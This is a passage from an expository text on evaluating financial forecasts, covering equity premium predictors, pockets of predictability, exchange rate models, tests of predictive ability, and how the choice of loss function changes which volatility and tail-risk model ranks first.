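where $r_t$ is the premium in year $t$ and $x_{t-1}$ is the predictor a year earlier. Welch and Goyal re-estimated the coefficients every year on the data available by then, and compared each forecast with the average premium so far. The table shows out-of-sample R², with a small adjustment for the number of coefficients. The full test period usually begins 20 years after a predictor's data do.

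| Predictor | Full test period | 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to share prices | −2.06% | −15.14% |
| Book value relative to market value | −1.72% | −29.31% |
| Business investment relative to capital | −1.77% | −18.02% |
| Shares as a fraction of new shares and bonds | 2.04% | −15.33% |

All four predictors did much worse than the historical mean in the last 30 years, so they must have beaten it earlier. Much of that earlier success came from the recession of 1973 to 1975, after the oil shock. The S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then recovered to 95 by June 1975. These years account for over half of the dividend ratio's gains between 1937 and 1984 and about half of the investment ratio's gains. Without these years, the share of new issues would not have a positive score for the full period.

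Critics replied that out-of-sample tests have little power, so even a good predictor can fail them. Welch and Goyal answered that low power would make forecasts poor early on, when there are few data to estimate the coefficients, and better later. They found that forecasts were better early on and worse later. This is a good argument against a stable relationship, but it doesn't show whether the old relationships broke down or never existed. Three consecutive years in an unusual recession are weak evidence for either explanation.

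Flexible approaches did even worse. A regression on all the predictors had an in-sample R² of 13.8% but an out-of-sample R² of −139%. Choosing each year the model with the smallest accumulated error gave an out-of-sample R² of −22.5%.

How well some predictors perform also depends on the horizon. For five-year premiums, the investment ratio had an R² of 13.0% over the full test period and 28.0% over the last 30 years. In 1997 it implied a premium of about −1% for 1998 to 2002, while the historical mean implied 31%. The actual premium was −23%. But 30 years contain only six separate five-year periods, and Welch and Goyal attribute the ratio's success to the crash of 2000.

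A small change to the forecasting rule can matter as much as the choice of predictor. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson argued that a sensible investor would never forecast a negative premium. Replacing negative monthly forecasts with zero raised the dividend ratio's R² from −0.30% to 0.17%, and that of the Treasury bill rate from −0.08% to 0.25%. Forecasts from both predictors had been less accurate than the historical mean and became more accurate than it, although the predictors themselves were unchanged.

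### The predictors that survived

*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 newer papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, which leaves fewer than ten. The samples include the years in which the original researchers discovered the predictors, which should have made the results look better.

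An earlier version, with data to 2020, covered 46 variables, old and new. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, only five were still statistically significant predictors of the premium. Using the original data, Goyal and colleagues reproduced the findings of all but two of the 26 papers, so errors in the old calculations can't explain most of the failures.

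Even the five surviving predictors relied on particular years. A measure of aggressive corporate accounting did best during the market's fall from 2000 to 2002, and a survey of banks' credit standards gained much of its accuracy in four years. The investment ratio forecast poorly from 1975 to 1998 and then improved. None of the five produced a trading strategy that significantly outperformed holding shares throughout.

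Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* also lists each predictor's coefficient in the first and second halves of its sample. The sign changed in 19 of 54 regressions, but this doesn't prove that real relationships reversed, because a useless predictor would change sign about half the time. The 15 regressions with a significant coefficient over the whole sample are more informative, and eight of them had a negative out-of-sample R².

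### Pockets of predictability

A predictor that works only in certain periods could still be useful if an investor could recognize those periods. In *Pockets of Predictability*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) argued that US stock returns are predictable in short "pockets" separated by long periods with no predictability. An average over many decades would hide this pattern.

Their method has two steps. First, they regress daily returns, minus the interest rate, on a predictor such as the dividend ratio. The regression uses the previous two and a half years and gives recent days more weight, so an observation from halfway back counts 75% as much as the latest one. Second, they compare the squared errors of the historical mean $\bar r_t$ and the regression forecast $\hat r_t$:

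$$\text{SED}_t = (r_t-\bar r_t)^2-(r_t-\hat r_t)^2.$$

A positive value means the regression was more accurate that day. Farmer and colleagues fit a trend to recent values and define a pocket as a period when the trend implies that the next value will be positive.

While preparing a replication, also titled *Pockets of Predictability*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) found an error in the original code. The second step used data from before and after each date, so whether 1 July counted as part of a pocket depended partly on how accurate the regression was after 1 July. Correcting the error invalidated most of the original conclusions.

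In their reply, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, acknowledged the error. They pointed out that the return forecasts themselves had used only past data, so the error affected only the identification of pockets. The corrected method produced many very short pockets, some lasting a single period, because the forecasts were noisy. Their solution was to shrink the forecasts towards zero:

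$$\tilde r_t=\frac{\hat\lambda}{1+g}\,\hat r_t,$$

where $\hat\lambda$, which they keep between zero and one, measures how well the forecasts have recently matched returns. With their choice of $g=2$, the new forecast is at most a third of the original. They also dropped the trend and required a pocket to last at least 21 trading days.

These changes restored the main findings. Pockets covered 27% to 32% of the sample, depending on the predictor. For the dividend ratio, the regression's R² was 0.099% inside pockets and 0.005% over the whole sample. But the Treasury bill rate predicted returns better outside its pockets than inside them, and many pockets could have arisen by chance. In a simulation test, only 11 of the dividend ratio's 54 pockets were significant.

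Farmer and colleagues designed the fix after seeing the corrected method fail, so its sensitivity to small changes matters. In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) identified nine decisions in the method and tested all 19,440 combinations of reasonable-looking options. Most failed to reproduce the strong results. One strategy had an annual alpha of 4.51% (return beyond what its exposure to the market explains). Restoring the trend reduced the alpha to 1.65%, and shrinking the forecasts towards the historical mean instead of zero reduced it to 1.05%.

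The 19,440 variants share the same data and some are less sensible than others, so the share that failed isn't the probability that pockets don't exist. The results by period are harder to dismiss. Most pocket models significantly outperformed the historical mean before 1990, but their test statistics were roughly half as large in 1990–2016 and usually not significant. At trading costs of 0.1%, no strategy had a significant alpha in the later period.

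The thesis *Daily Returns Predictability* extended the data to 2024 and found the same contrast between hindsight and real time. When the classification used future data, pockets of predictability were few, long and strong. With only past data, they were shorter and more numerous, and the regressions explained less within them. The best forecast probably changed over time, but there is little evidence that an investor could have known when to switch.

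### Exchange rates and the random walk

The random walk is the benchmark for exchange rate forecasts. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) compared it with several economic and statistical models of the dollar at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. The economic models related exchange rates to variables such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Neither the economic nor the statistical models reliably outperformed the random walk.

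Meese and Rogoff even gave the economic models an advantage. To forecast the exchange rate a year ahead, a real forecaster would also have to forecast next year's money supply and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff used the actual values, so errors in forecasting these inputs can't explain the models' failure.

Later researchers reported many models that did beat the random walk. Rossi (2013) reviewed their work in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, ran new tests, and concluded that predictability depends on the predictor, horizon, sample period, model and evaluation method. The evidence was strongest for linear models with few coefficients, and for predictors based on a country's net foreign assets or on the Taylor rule, which describes how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and economic activity.

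The choice of test can change the conclusion even when the forecasts stay the same. Both sides of the pockets dispute used the Clark-West test, which adjusts for the noise a larger model adds by estimating extra coefficients. If a predictor is useless, its true coefficient is zero, but the estimate won't be exactly zero and will add noise to the forecast. To correct for this, the test adds back the average squared gap between the two models' forecasts.

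For instance, suppose the random walk's mean squared error is 100, the economic model's is 101 and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 3. The random walk is more accurate by 1, but the economic model is ahead by $100-(101-3)=2$ in the Clark-West comparison. If that difference of 2 is statistically significant, the predictor contains some information about exchange rates, even though a forecaster would have done better with the random walk.

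### Two tests for changing performance

The Diebold-Mariano test can miss a change in which model forecasts better. In the example below, $d_t$ is again the loss of model A minus the loss of model B, and its values are independent across days.

| Market | Days | Average $d_t$ | Standard deviation | $t$-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 900 | −0.02 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Turbulent | 100 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
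| All days | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.275 | 0.0 |

Model A is slightly better on calm days, and model B is much better on turbulent ones. Turbulent days are just rare enough that the differences cancel exactly, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is zero. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the choice of model doesn't matter.

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test that can detect this. The null hypothesis is that no information available at time $t$ helps predict which model will have the lower loss next:

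$$E[d_{t+1}\mid \mathcal{F}_t]=0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the information. The researcher chooses variables from that information, such as yesterday's volatility, and tests whether they predict $d_{t+1}$. If the variable is a label with two values, calm and turbulent, the one-step statistic is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k\,\bar d_k^{\,2}}{s_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of days with label $k$, $\bar d_k$ is their average loss difference and $s_k$ is the average of the squared differences. In the example this is $8.9+8.3=17.2$, far above the 5% cutoff of 5.99.

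The regime label has to be known before the forecast is made. If it is based on yesterday's volatility, the test also suggests a rule, such as using model A after calm days and model B after turbulent ones. Forecasters couldn't follow that rule if the label depended on today's volatility, which they don't yet know. Giacomini and White also treat the length of the training history as part of the forecasting method, so the same equation estimated on a longer or shorter history counts as a different method.

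The fluctuation test of Giacomini and Rossi (2010), from *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, needs no label. It computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a window of $m$ days that moves through the sample:

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1} d_j,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss differences, adjusted for correlation over time. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate throughout. Since the researcher looks for the largest value among many windows, the cutoff has to be higher than 1.96. With windows that cover a tenth of the sample, it is about 3.39.

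If all 100 turbulent days in the example were consecutive, the statistic for a 100-day window would peak at about 6.5, ignoring the adjustment for correlation. If they were spread evenly, each window would contain about ten, the differences would cancel and the test would detect nothing. The fluctuation test is therefore suited to lasting changes, such as the decline in equity premium forecasts after 1975. The Giacomini-White test can detect a pattern that recurs in short bursts, but only if the researcher picks a variable that tracks it.

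### A change of leader between calm and turbulent days

*Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (Zhong, 2026) reports volatility results much like this example. Zhong forecast the next day's variance for six exchange-traded funds, which hold US shares, emerging-market shares, gold or long-term Treasury bonds. The test covers 2,219 trading days from March 2017 to December 2025. Zhong estimated each day's actual variance from its opening, highest, lowest and closing prices.

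The table gives median QLIKE losses across the six funds, with days grouped by volatility. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a neural network similar to the LSTM, GARCH-t is a GARCH model with Student's t shocks, and FIGARCH is a GARCH model with long memory.

| Forecast | All days | Low volatility | Middle | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.459 | 0.236 | 0.126 | 1.001 |
| GARCH-t | 0.569 | 0.946 | 0.457 | 0.288 |
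| FIGARCH | 0.578 | 0.946 | 0.478 | 0.296 |
| XGBoost | 0.543 | 0.631 | 0.145 | 0.836 |
| HAR | 0.360 | 0.445 | 0.138 | 0.457 |
| Switch based on the VIX | 0.401 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.622 |
| Zhong's routing method | 0.323 | 0.477 | 0.177 | 0.369 |

The GRU had about a quarter of GARCH-t's loss when volatility was low and more than three times its loss when volatility was high. HAR had the lowest overall loss of the five individual models without leading in any of the three groups. (The medians hide one failure. HAR badly underestimated the variance of the Treasury fund, where its QLIKE was extremely high.)

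The reversal is large, but the evidence is weakened because Zhong grouped the days using the same measure of volatility that the models were forecasting. When days are grouped by outcome, forecasts that are always low do well on calm days and forecasts that are always high do well on turbulent ones, even if neither contains any information.

If tomorrow's variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 and there is no way to tell which, the best constant forecast under QLIKE is the mean, 1.25.

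| Constant forecast | Loss if variance is 0.5 | Loss if variance is 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.807 | 0.429 |
| 1.25 | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.223 |
| 1.8 | 0.559 | 0.006 | 0.282 |

The best forecast has the lowest average loss but comes second in both groups. HAR's results have a similar pattern. On Zhong's separate measure of underpredicted variance, the GRU had the largest losses and GARCH-t the smallest, which also fits this explanation. Some of the reversal could therefore come from one model forecasting consistently low and the other consistently high, rather than from either modeling a particular regime better.

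The switching rule in the table is a better test because it uses information available in advance. It selects GARCH-t when the VIX is above 20 and the GRU otherwise. The VIX measures the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next 30 days. If it separated the two groups of days perfectly, the rule would match the GRU on low-volatility days and GARCH-t on high-volatility days. The rule's loss was close to the GRU's on low-volatility days (0.309 against 0.236) but much higher than GARCH-t's on high-volatility days (0.622 against 0.288). Overall, the rule did worse than HAR. Many high-volatility days must have followed days when the VIX was still low.

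### Zhong's routing method

Zhong's own method makes this choice more gradually. It works in four steps:

1. It scores each model by QLIKE plus a penalty for underprediction, measured relative to the best model on the same day. The score covers the last 252 days and gives more weight to recent days and to days on which markets looked like today. The comparison uses the VIX, recent volatility and two interest rate spreads, among other variables.
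2. It keeps the models with competitive scores, normally one in calm markets and up to two in stressed markets.
3. It builds a calm forecast from the GRU, XGBoost and HAR, and a stress forecast from GARCH-t, FIGARCH and HAR. Zhong fixed these two groups before the evaluation.
4. It blends the two forecasts according to a stress score between zero and one. When stress is high or the models disagree strongly, the final forecast can't fall below HAR's.

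The fourth step also mixes in the forecast of the model with the lowest average loss over the past 252 days. Zhong uses this model as the main benchmark. Against this benchmark, routing reduced QLIKE by 24% on high-volatility days and increased it on the others. The overall median fell by about 12%. The improvement was significant in Diebold-Mariano tests for three of the six funds, all of which hold US shares.

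On 67% of days, the best model wasn't among those that routing kept. Zhong concludes that the method helps mainly by avoiding bad choices, which is plausible because it had the lowest overall loss without leading in any group. Its advantage on turbulent days also depends partly on the stress forecast being tilted upward, since it uses a high percentile of the models' forecasts instead of the median.

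### Regimes learned before the test

*Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (Chagas, Bento and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting days by their outcomes. It covers Bitcoin, Ether and five funds that track US shares, gold or oil, from May 2021 to March 2026. Its main target is volatility over the next five days.

Chagas and colleagues used a neural network to summarize each 64-day stretch of market data as 64 numbers. They divided each asset's stretches into three clusters, using only the first 70% of its data, and ranked the clusters from calm to stressed. They assigned each day in the test period to the nearest of these clusters, so its label depended on the previous 64 days and not on the volatility that the models were forecasting.

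Chagas and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could have quite different biases. Twelve of their 16 models had an RMSE between 0.025 and 0.027. To compare biases, they divided each model's largest average error in any regime by a combination of its overall bias and its RMSE. Among the 12 similar models, this score ranged from 0.73 for a penalized linear regression to 1.37 for an LSTM, which had the lowest RMSE of all 16 models.

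PatchTST, one of the less accurate models, shows how errors can cancel across regimes. Its average bias was zero to three decimal places, but in the calm regime it overestimated volatility by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.024). Actual volatility in that regime averaged 0.0255, so the forecasts were more than 50% too high on average.

The differences among the 12 similar models are much less certain. Chagas and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the worst regime of each of 15 models, and only six of the intervals excluded zero. The LSTM's worst bias was −0.006, with an interval from −0.010 to −0.001. The linear model's was −0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.003. These intervals overlap substantially, so the difference in the two models' bias scores could be due to chance.

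Regime labels that a forecaster can assign in advance may also fit later data badly. In the test period, average volatility was slightly higher in the "intermediate" regime (0.0492) than in the "stress" regime (0.0473). Cryptocurrencies made up 66% of the intermediate observations but only 8% of the calm ones, so the differences between regimes partly reflect differences between assets.

### How many crises are enough

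Regimes can also change the size of a model's lead without changing which model leads, in which case a forecaster can choose a model without identifying the regime. *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets* (Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem, 2026) combined a linear model that allows for extreme shocks with a recurrent network that predicts what the linear model misses. The combination outperformed conventional models and stand-alone machine learning on all six energy, technology, utility and broad share funds. Its lead grew during the Covid crisis and the energy shock that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

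Covid, the Ukraine energy shock and the oil shock in the equity premium record are all periods that researchers identified afterwards. Choosing periods this way makes it easy to find reversals by accident. If five equally good models compete in three regimes and the results are independent, the chance that the same one leads in all three is $1/25$, or 4%, so we should expect more than one leader even if regimes have no effect. Researchers can also move the boundaries of a crisis by a few weeks or try several volatility thresholds, which gives them more chances to find a striking split.

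Some of the designs above avoid this hindsight. A Giacomini-White test does so if the researcher chooses the conditioning variable before seeing the losses. The clusters of Chagas and colleagues, Zhong's VIX rule and the corrected version of the pockets method all use only information available at the time. Splitting the sample at a fixed date, such as its midpoint, prevents researchers from choosing a convenient boundary but doesn't help a forecaster predict which regime comes next.

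Setting the regimes in advance doesn't increase the number of crises. Zhong's high-volatility group contains hundreds of days, but many belong to the same few episodes, and the six funds often became volatile at the same time. Suppose a test period contains five separate crises and model B beats model A in all of them. If the models were equally good, the probability that one of them would win all five is $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 6%, so B's perfect record would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

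## Studies in which the ranking depends on the score

Two researchers can score the same forecasts on the same days and rank different models first. Sometimes this happens because one of them chose an unsuitable score. But suitable scores can also produce different rankings, because forecasts go wrong in different ways and each score weights those errors differently.

### Different scores have different best forecasts

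Suppose tomorrow's variance will be 1 with 80% probability and 6 with 20% probability. Three forecasters know this, but each has to give a single number. One gives the median (1), another gives the mean (2), and the third gives the 90% quantile (6). The table shows their expected losses. The tick loss here is for the 90% quantile, so it equals 0.9 per unit when the forecast is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high.

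| Forecast | MSE | MAE | Tick loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 5 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 (mean) | 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 6 (90% quantile) | 20 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

Each of the three forecasters comes first on one score, although they all have the same information. Real variances are skewed in the same way, with many calm days and a few very volatile ones, so a model that does well on MAE will usually forecast too little variance on average. The log score evaluates the whole forecast distribution, which avoids the choice between the mean and the median, but it only works for models that produce one.

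### Equal errors with unequal penalties

The mean is the best forecast under both MSE and QLIKE, but the two scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently. QLIKE penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high by the same amount. It also depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so forecasting half the true variance gets the same penalty on a calm day as in a crisis. MSE depends on the difference, which is usually far larger in a crisis. Suppose the variance is 1 on 95 calm days and 25 on five turbulent ones. Forecaster A predicts 0.5 on the calm days and 24 on the turbulent ones, while forecaster B predicts 1 and 20. A has the lower MSE, 0.29 against 1.25, because B's large errors on the five turbulent days outweigh A's small errors on the 95 calm ones. But B has a much lower QLIKE, 0.001 against 0.292. An MSE ranking of variance forecasts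 can therefore depend almost entirely on a few turbulent days.

### Small residuals with a poor likelihood

Residuals and likelihood can also point to different models. Suppose model A's errors have a variance of 1.00, but the model states a standard deviation of 0.5. Model B's errors have a variance of 1.05, and it states their standard deviation correctly. Both forecast normal distributions and neither is biased. If $v$ is the actual error variance and $s$ the stated standard deviation, the expected log score is

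$$E[\text{LogS}] = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi)-\log s-\frac{v}{2s^2}.$$

This gives log scores of −2.23 for A and −1.44 for B. A has the lower MSE, but B has the better log score because A's predictive distribution is far too narrow.

A's fault is easy to fix. With a stated standard deviation of 1, A would have a log score of −1.42 and lead on both scores. Any value between 0.86 and 1.18 would also put it ahead on both. Before concluding that B is the better model, it is worth checking whether A's past errors could have been used to widen its distribution. Both RMSE and the log score can miss other problems, such as the opposite biases in different regimes that Chagas and colleagues found.

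### When nobody can observe the outcome

Researchers cannot observe true volatility, so they score volatility forecasts against a proxy, such as the squared daily return, which is unbiased but very noisy. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) identifies which loss functions are "robust", meaning that they rank any two forecasts the same way with an unbiased proxy as with the true variance.

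MSE is robust because the noise adds the same amount to every forecast's loss. If $\sigma^2$ is the true variance, $\hat\sigma^2$ the proxy and $h$ the forecast, then

$$E\left[(\hat\sigma^2-h)^2\right] = E\left[(\sigma^2-h)^2\right]+E\left[(\hat\sigma^2-\sigma^2)^2\right],$$

and the last term doesn't depend on $h$. QLIKE is robust for a similar reason, since the only part that involves both the forecast and the proxy is $\hat\sigma^2/h$, where errors in the proxy average out.

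Absolute error isn't robust. Suppose the true variance is always 1 and returns are normal. Scored against squared returns, the correct forecast of 1 has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.97, but a forecast of 0.45 has an MAE of 0.86. The lower forecast scores better because 0.45 is the median of squared returns, and the median minimizes MAE.

Patton calculated the best forecast under each of nine common loss functions. The table shows each forecast as a multiple of the true variance. The first two columns of figures use squared daily returns as the proxy for variance, and the last uses realized variance from 78 five-minute returns.

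| Loss | Normal returns | Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | Five-minute data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE or QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of log variance | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Squared error of volatility | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Absolute error (three versions) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Squared proportional error | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.03 |
| Absolute proportional error | 2.36 | 2.73 | 1.02 |

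With fat-tailed returns, one loss function is lowest for a forecast of about a fifth of the true variance and another for a forecast of six times the true variance. It is therefore not surprising that older studies using several of these loss functions found conflicting winners. Five-minute data remove nearly all of the distortion, at least in Patton's simple setting of no price jumps and constant volatility within the day. However, many assets don't have reliable five-minute data.

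A robust loss protects a ranking from noise in the proxy, but two robust losses can still produce different rankings. Of the infinitely many robust losses, MSE is the only one that depends solely on the difference between outcome and forecast, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio. Patton compared RiskMetrics with a 60-day average of squared returns on 2,500 days of IBM data from 1994 to 2003. With QLIKE and realized variance, RiskMetrics was significantly better, with Diebold-Mariano statistics between 2.2 and 2.7. With MSE, the 60-day average was slightly ahead, but no statistic exceeded 0.8 in absolute value. The rankings differed, but only the QLIKE result was significant, which is a much weaker disagreement than two significant results in opposite directions.

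Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020) show in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* that two losses that are robust to noise in the volatility proxy can give completely contradictory rankings. They object to the common practice of using only robust losses and propose two losses derived from fat-tailed likelihoods instead. These are less sensitive to extreme observations but not exactly robust, so they do not guarantee that the true variance ranks first. That is a reasonable compromise when a few days would otherwise decide the result.

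### Why suitable scores disagree about imperfect models

Statisticians call a loss consistent for the mean if no other forecast has a lower expected loss than the mean. A common recommendation is to name the quantity being forecast and then use any loss that is consistent for it. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that this is safe only under three conditions:

- each model has the right form;
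- its coefficients contain no estimation error;
- one forecaster knows everything that the other knows, and more.

If all three conditions hold, every consistent loss gives the same ranking, but if any of them fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. The same is true of forecasts of quantiles and of whole distributions, where a score is "proper" if the true distribution has the best expected score. Financial forecasters hardly ever meet all three conditions.

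The ranking can depend on the score because imperfect forecasts make their errors in different places, whereas a correct forecast based on better information is at least as good for every purpose. Patton simulated a persistent series and compared a random walk with a five-lag autoregression. The random walk had the wrong form but no parameters to estimate, while the autoregression had the right form but was estimated from only the latest 100 observations. The random walk had the lower mean squared error. The autoregression did better under other losses that are also consistent for the mean but punish some large errors much more severely.

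Distribution forecasts gave a similar result. The simulated returns had changing volatility and a long left tail. One forecast was a normal distribution with the variance of the last 100 days, and the other reused those 100 returns. The normal distribution did better under a score that weighted both tails equally, but reusing past returns did better under one that put most of the weight on the left tail. Both scores are proper, and a risk manager and an options trader could reasonably choose different ones.

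The loss also affects how a model should be fitted. In Patton's example, a forecaster fits a straight line to data generated by $y=x^2$ plus noise, where $x$ has a mean and variance of 1. The best slope is 2 under squared error but 4 or 1 under two other losses that are consistent for the mean. This complicates comparisons between volatility models. Fitting GARCH with a normal likelihood amounts to minimizing QLIKE against squared returns, while HAR is usually fitted by least squares, which minimizes squared error. Each model may therefore have an advantage on the score that matches its training.

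Patton advises announcing one specific loss function before forecasters submit anything, so that they can fit their models to it. This also stops researchers from trying several loss functions and reporting the one that suits their own model.

### A regime model that loses on MSE and leads on log score

Ataei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Financial Chaos*, forecast an index of how differently the 1,000 largest US stocks move from one another. They made 252 one-month-ahead forecasts of its logarithm, from January 2005 to December 2025. Some of their models have three hidden regimes, and some allow "bursts", random upward jumps that give the forecast a long right tail. The table shows six of the 18 models.

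| Model | MSE | Log score | Log score without March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, normal shocks | 0.102 | −0.324 | −0.212 |
| HAR with controls, Student's t shocks | 0.101 | −0.253 | −0.214 |
| HAR with bursts | 0.101 | −0.231 | −0.197 |
| Three regimes, normal shocks | 0.111 | −0.353 | −0.326 |
| Three regimes with bursts and news (Bayesian) | 0.106 | −0.208 | −0.182 |
| HAR with bursts and news (Bayesian) | 0.099 | −0.205 | −0.172 |

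The three-regime model with bursts and news has a higher MSE than plain HAR but a much better log score. The regimes probably contribute little to the better log score, because the three-regime model with normal shocks is worse than HAR on both scores. HAR with bursts and news has the best result on both, so the choice of score doesn't change which model ranks first in the full list.

March 2020 accounts for about three-quarters of the regime model's lead over HAR. A normal distribution assigns almost no probability to a shock seven standard deviations from its mean, so such a shock lowers the log score by $7^2/2 = 24.5$ points. In that month, the log score was −26.6 for HAR with controls and normal shocks, −10.0 for the same model with Student's t shocks, and −8.7 for HAR with bursts. All three had nearly the same MSE over the whole period.

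None of the models was significantly better than HAR. The largest Diebold-Mariano statistic on the log score was 1.31, and the model confidence set excluded only the random walk and the first-order autoregression. The explanation for the reversal is convincing, since a fat tail must help when extreme events occur. But data from one pandemic aren't enough to estimate how much it will help on average over the next 20 years.

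### Likelihood on old data and on new data

The log score in that table measures likelihood on data not yet used to fit the models. The likelihood that researchers report after fitting a model is calculated on the same data that helped to choose the coefficients. In a standard model, each useless extra coefficient fits noise, which on average raises the in-sample log-likelihood by about 0.5 and lowers the log-likelihood of a new sample of the same size by about the same amount.

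Ataei and colleagues found that HAR with bursts fitted the full sample better with three regimes than with one, with log-likelihoods of −14.5 and −40.4. The 12 extra parameters would typically add about six points by chance in a standard model, far less than the actual gain of 26. Regime models don't follow that rule, so Ataei and colleagues also simulated data from the one-regime model, and the gain was still larger than chance would plausibly produce. On new data, however, the one-regime version had the better average log score, −0.231 against −0.249.

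The difference on new data is small enough to be due to chance, but the large in-sample lead is gone. One likely reason is that the regimes are unstable. When Ataei and colleagues estimated a similar three-regime model on 2008–2025 alone, it assigned only 40% of those months to the same regime as the full-sample version. The later years contained nothing like the long turmoil of 1998 to 2002, so the "highly chaotic" regime covered milder conditions.

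Researchers often correct for extra parameters with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts about three points of log-likelihood per parameter in a sample of this size. The one-regime model had the best BIC here, and BIC was a better guide to forecast performance than the raw likelihood, although such penalties can't account for a future change in the market.

### Likelihoods for the tail

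Adding up log scores only on days when the return falls below some threshold, as a risk manager concerned mostly with large losses might do, can rank a wrong forecast above the correct one. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) show this in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* by comparing a standard normal distribution with a Student's t distribution that has five degrees of freedom and the same variance. The t density is higher everywhere below about −2.5. If the threshold is below that point, the t forecast gets a better score on every day included, even if returns really are normal.

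The fault is that a forecaster pays nothing for predicting too many disasters. Diks and colleagues propose two remedies. Conditional likelihood divides the density by the total probability that the forecast gave to the tail, so it judges only the tail's shape. Censored likelihood also checks how often the tail should occur. For a threshold $r$, a forecast density $f$ and its cumulative distribution $F$, it is

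$$S = \begin{cases}\log f(y) & \text{if } y\le r,\\ \log\left(1-F(r)\right) & \text{if } y>r.\end{cases}$$

If $r=-3$ and returns are in fact normal, about 13 or 14 of 10,000 daily returns will fall below the threshold, and on those days the t forecast gains about 14 points in total. But it puts the daily chance of such a fall at 0.59%, when the true figure is 0.13%. Under censored likelihood, it loses about 45 points on the other days because of this error, so the normal forecast scores about 31 points higher overall. In simulations, Diks and colleagues found that censored likelihood worked better than the conditional version in every case they considered, because it uses more of the information.

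With a sound tail score, a change in ranking can reflect a real difference between the models' forecasts. A model that forecasts ordinary days well may rank first on the full log score but lower on the censored one. The ranking can also depend on how much of the tail is scored. In the comparison by Kole and colleagues, the normal distribution had better coverage than Student's t for the worst 5% of outcomes but not for the worst 1%.

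### Log loss and the Brier score

Some forecasts give only the probability of an event, such as a crash next month, and can be scored with the log loss or the Brier score. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both are proper, and lower is better. The main difference is that a single Brier score can't exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit.

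Suppose there are 100 crashes in 1,000 months. One forecaster gives a 10% chance of a crash every month. A second gives 18% in 500 of the months, which contain 90 of the crashes. In the other 500, which contain the remaining ten, the second forecaster gives 0.01%. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.084 against 0.090, but the worse log loss, 0.328 against 0.325, because log loss penalizes the 0.01% forecasts for those ten crashes so heavily that it outweighs the gain from separating riskier months from safer ones.

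*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2026) found a disagreement of this kind in real data. Lee forecast crashes in 18 portfolio strategies across Europe, Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region from 2015 to 2024. A month counted as a crash if its return was low enough to fall in the worst tenth of months before 2000. The basic model used past returns and volatility. An extended model added a residual measuring how far a strategy's recent performance had fallen below a fitted curve of gradual decline.

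| Model | Log loss, fitted once | Brier, fitted once | Log loss, refitted yearly | Brier, refitted yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past crash rate | 0.30201 | 0.08560 | 0.30003 | 0.08527 |
| Basic | 0.30419 | 0.08673 | 0.29941 | 0.08543 |
| Basic plus residual | 0.31123 | 0.08608 | 0.30174 | 0.08545 |

When Lee fitted the models once, adding the residual worsened the log loss but improved the Brier score. With yearly refitting, it worsened both. The disagreement between the scores matters little in practice, because forecasting with the past crash rate beat both models on both scores when they were fitted once. Lee also calculated 48 intervals for differences in log loss across regions, periods and models, and every one included zero. The intervals were wide enough to include both useful improvements and harm, so it remains unclear whether the residual helps.

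### Direction and profit

A trader may care only about whether the price will rise or fall. Researchers often report models that predict the direction correctly slightly more than half the time but have an R² near or below zero. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this result, which they treat as a puzzle, follows mostly from the mathematical relationship between the two measures.

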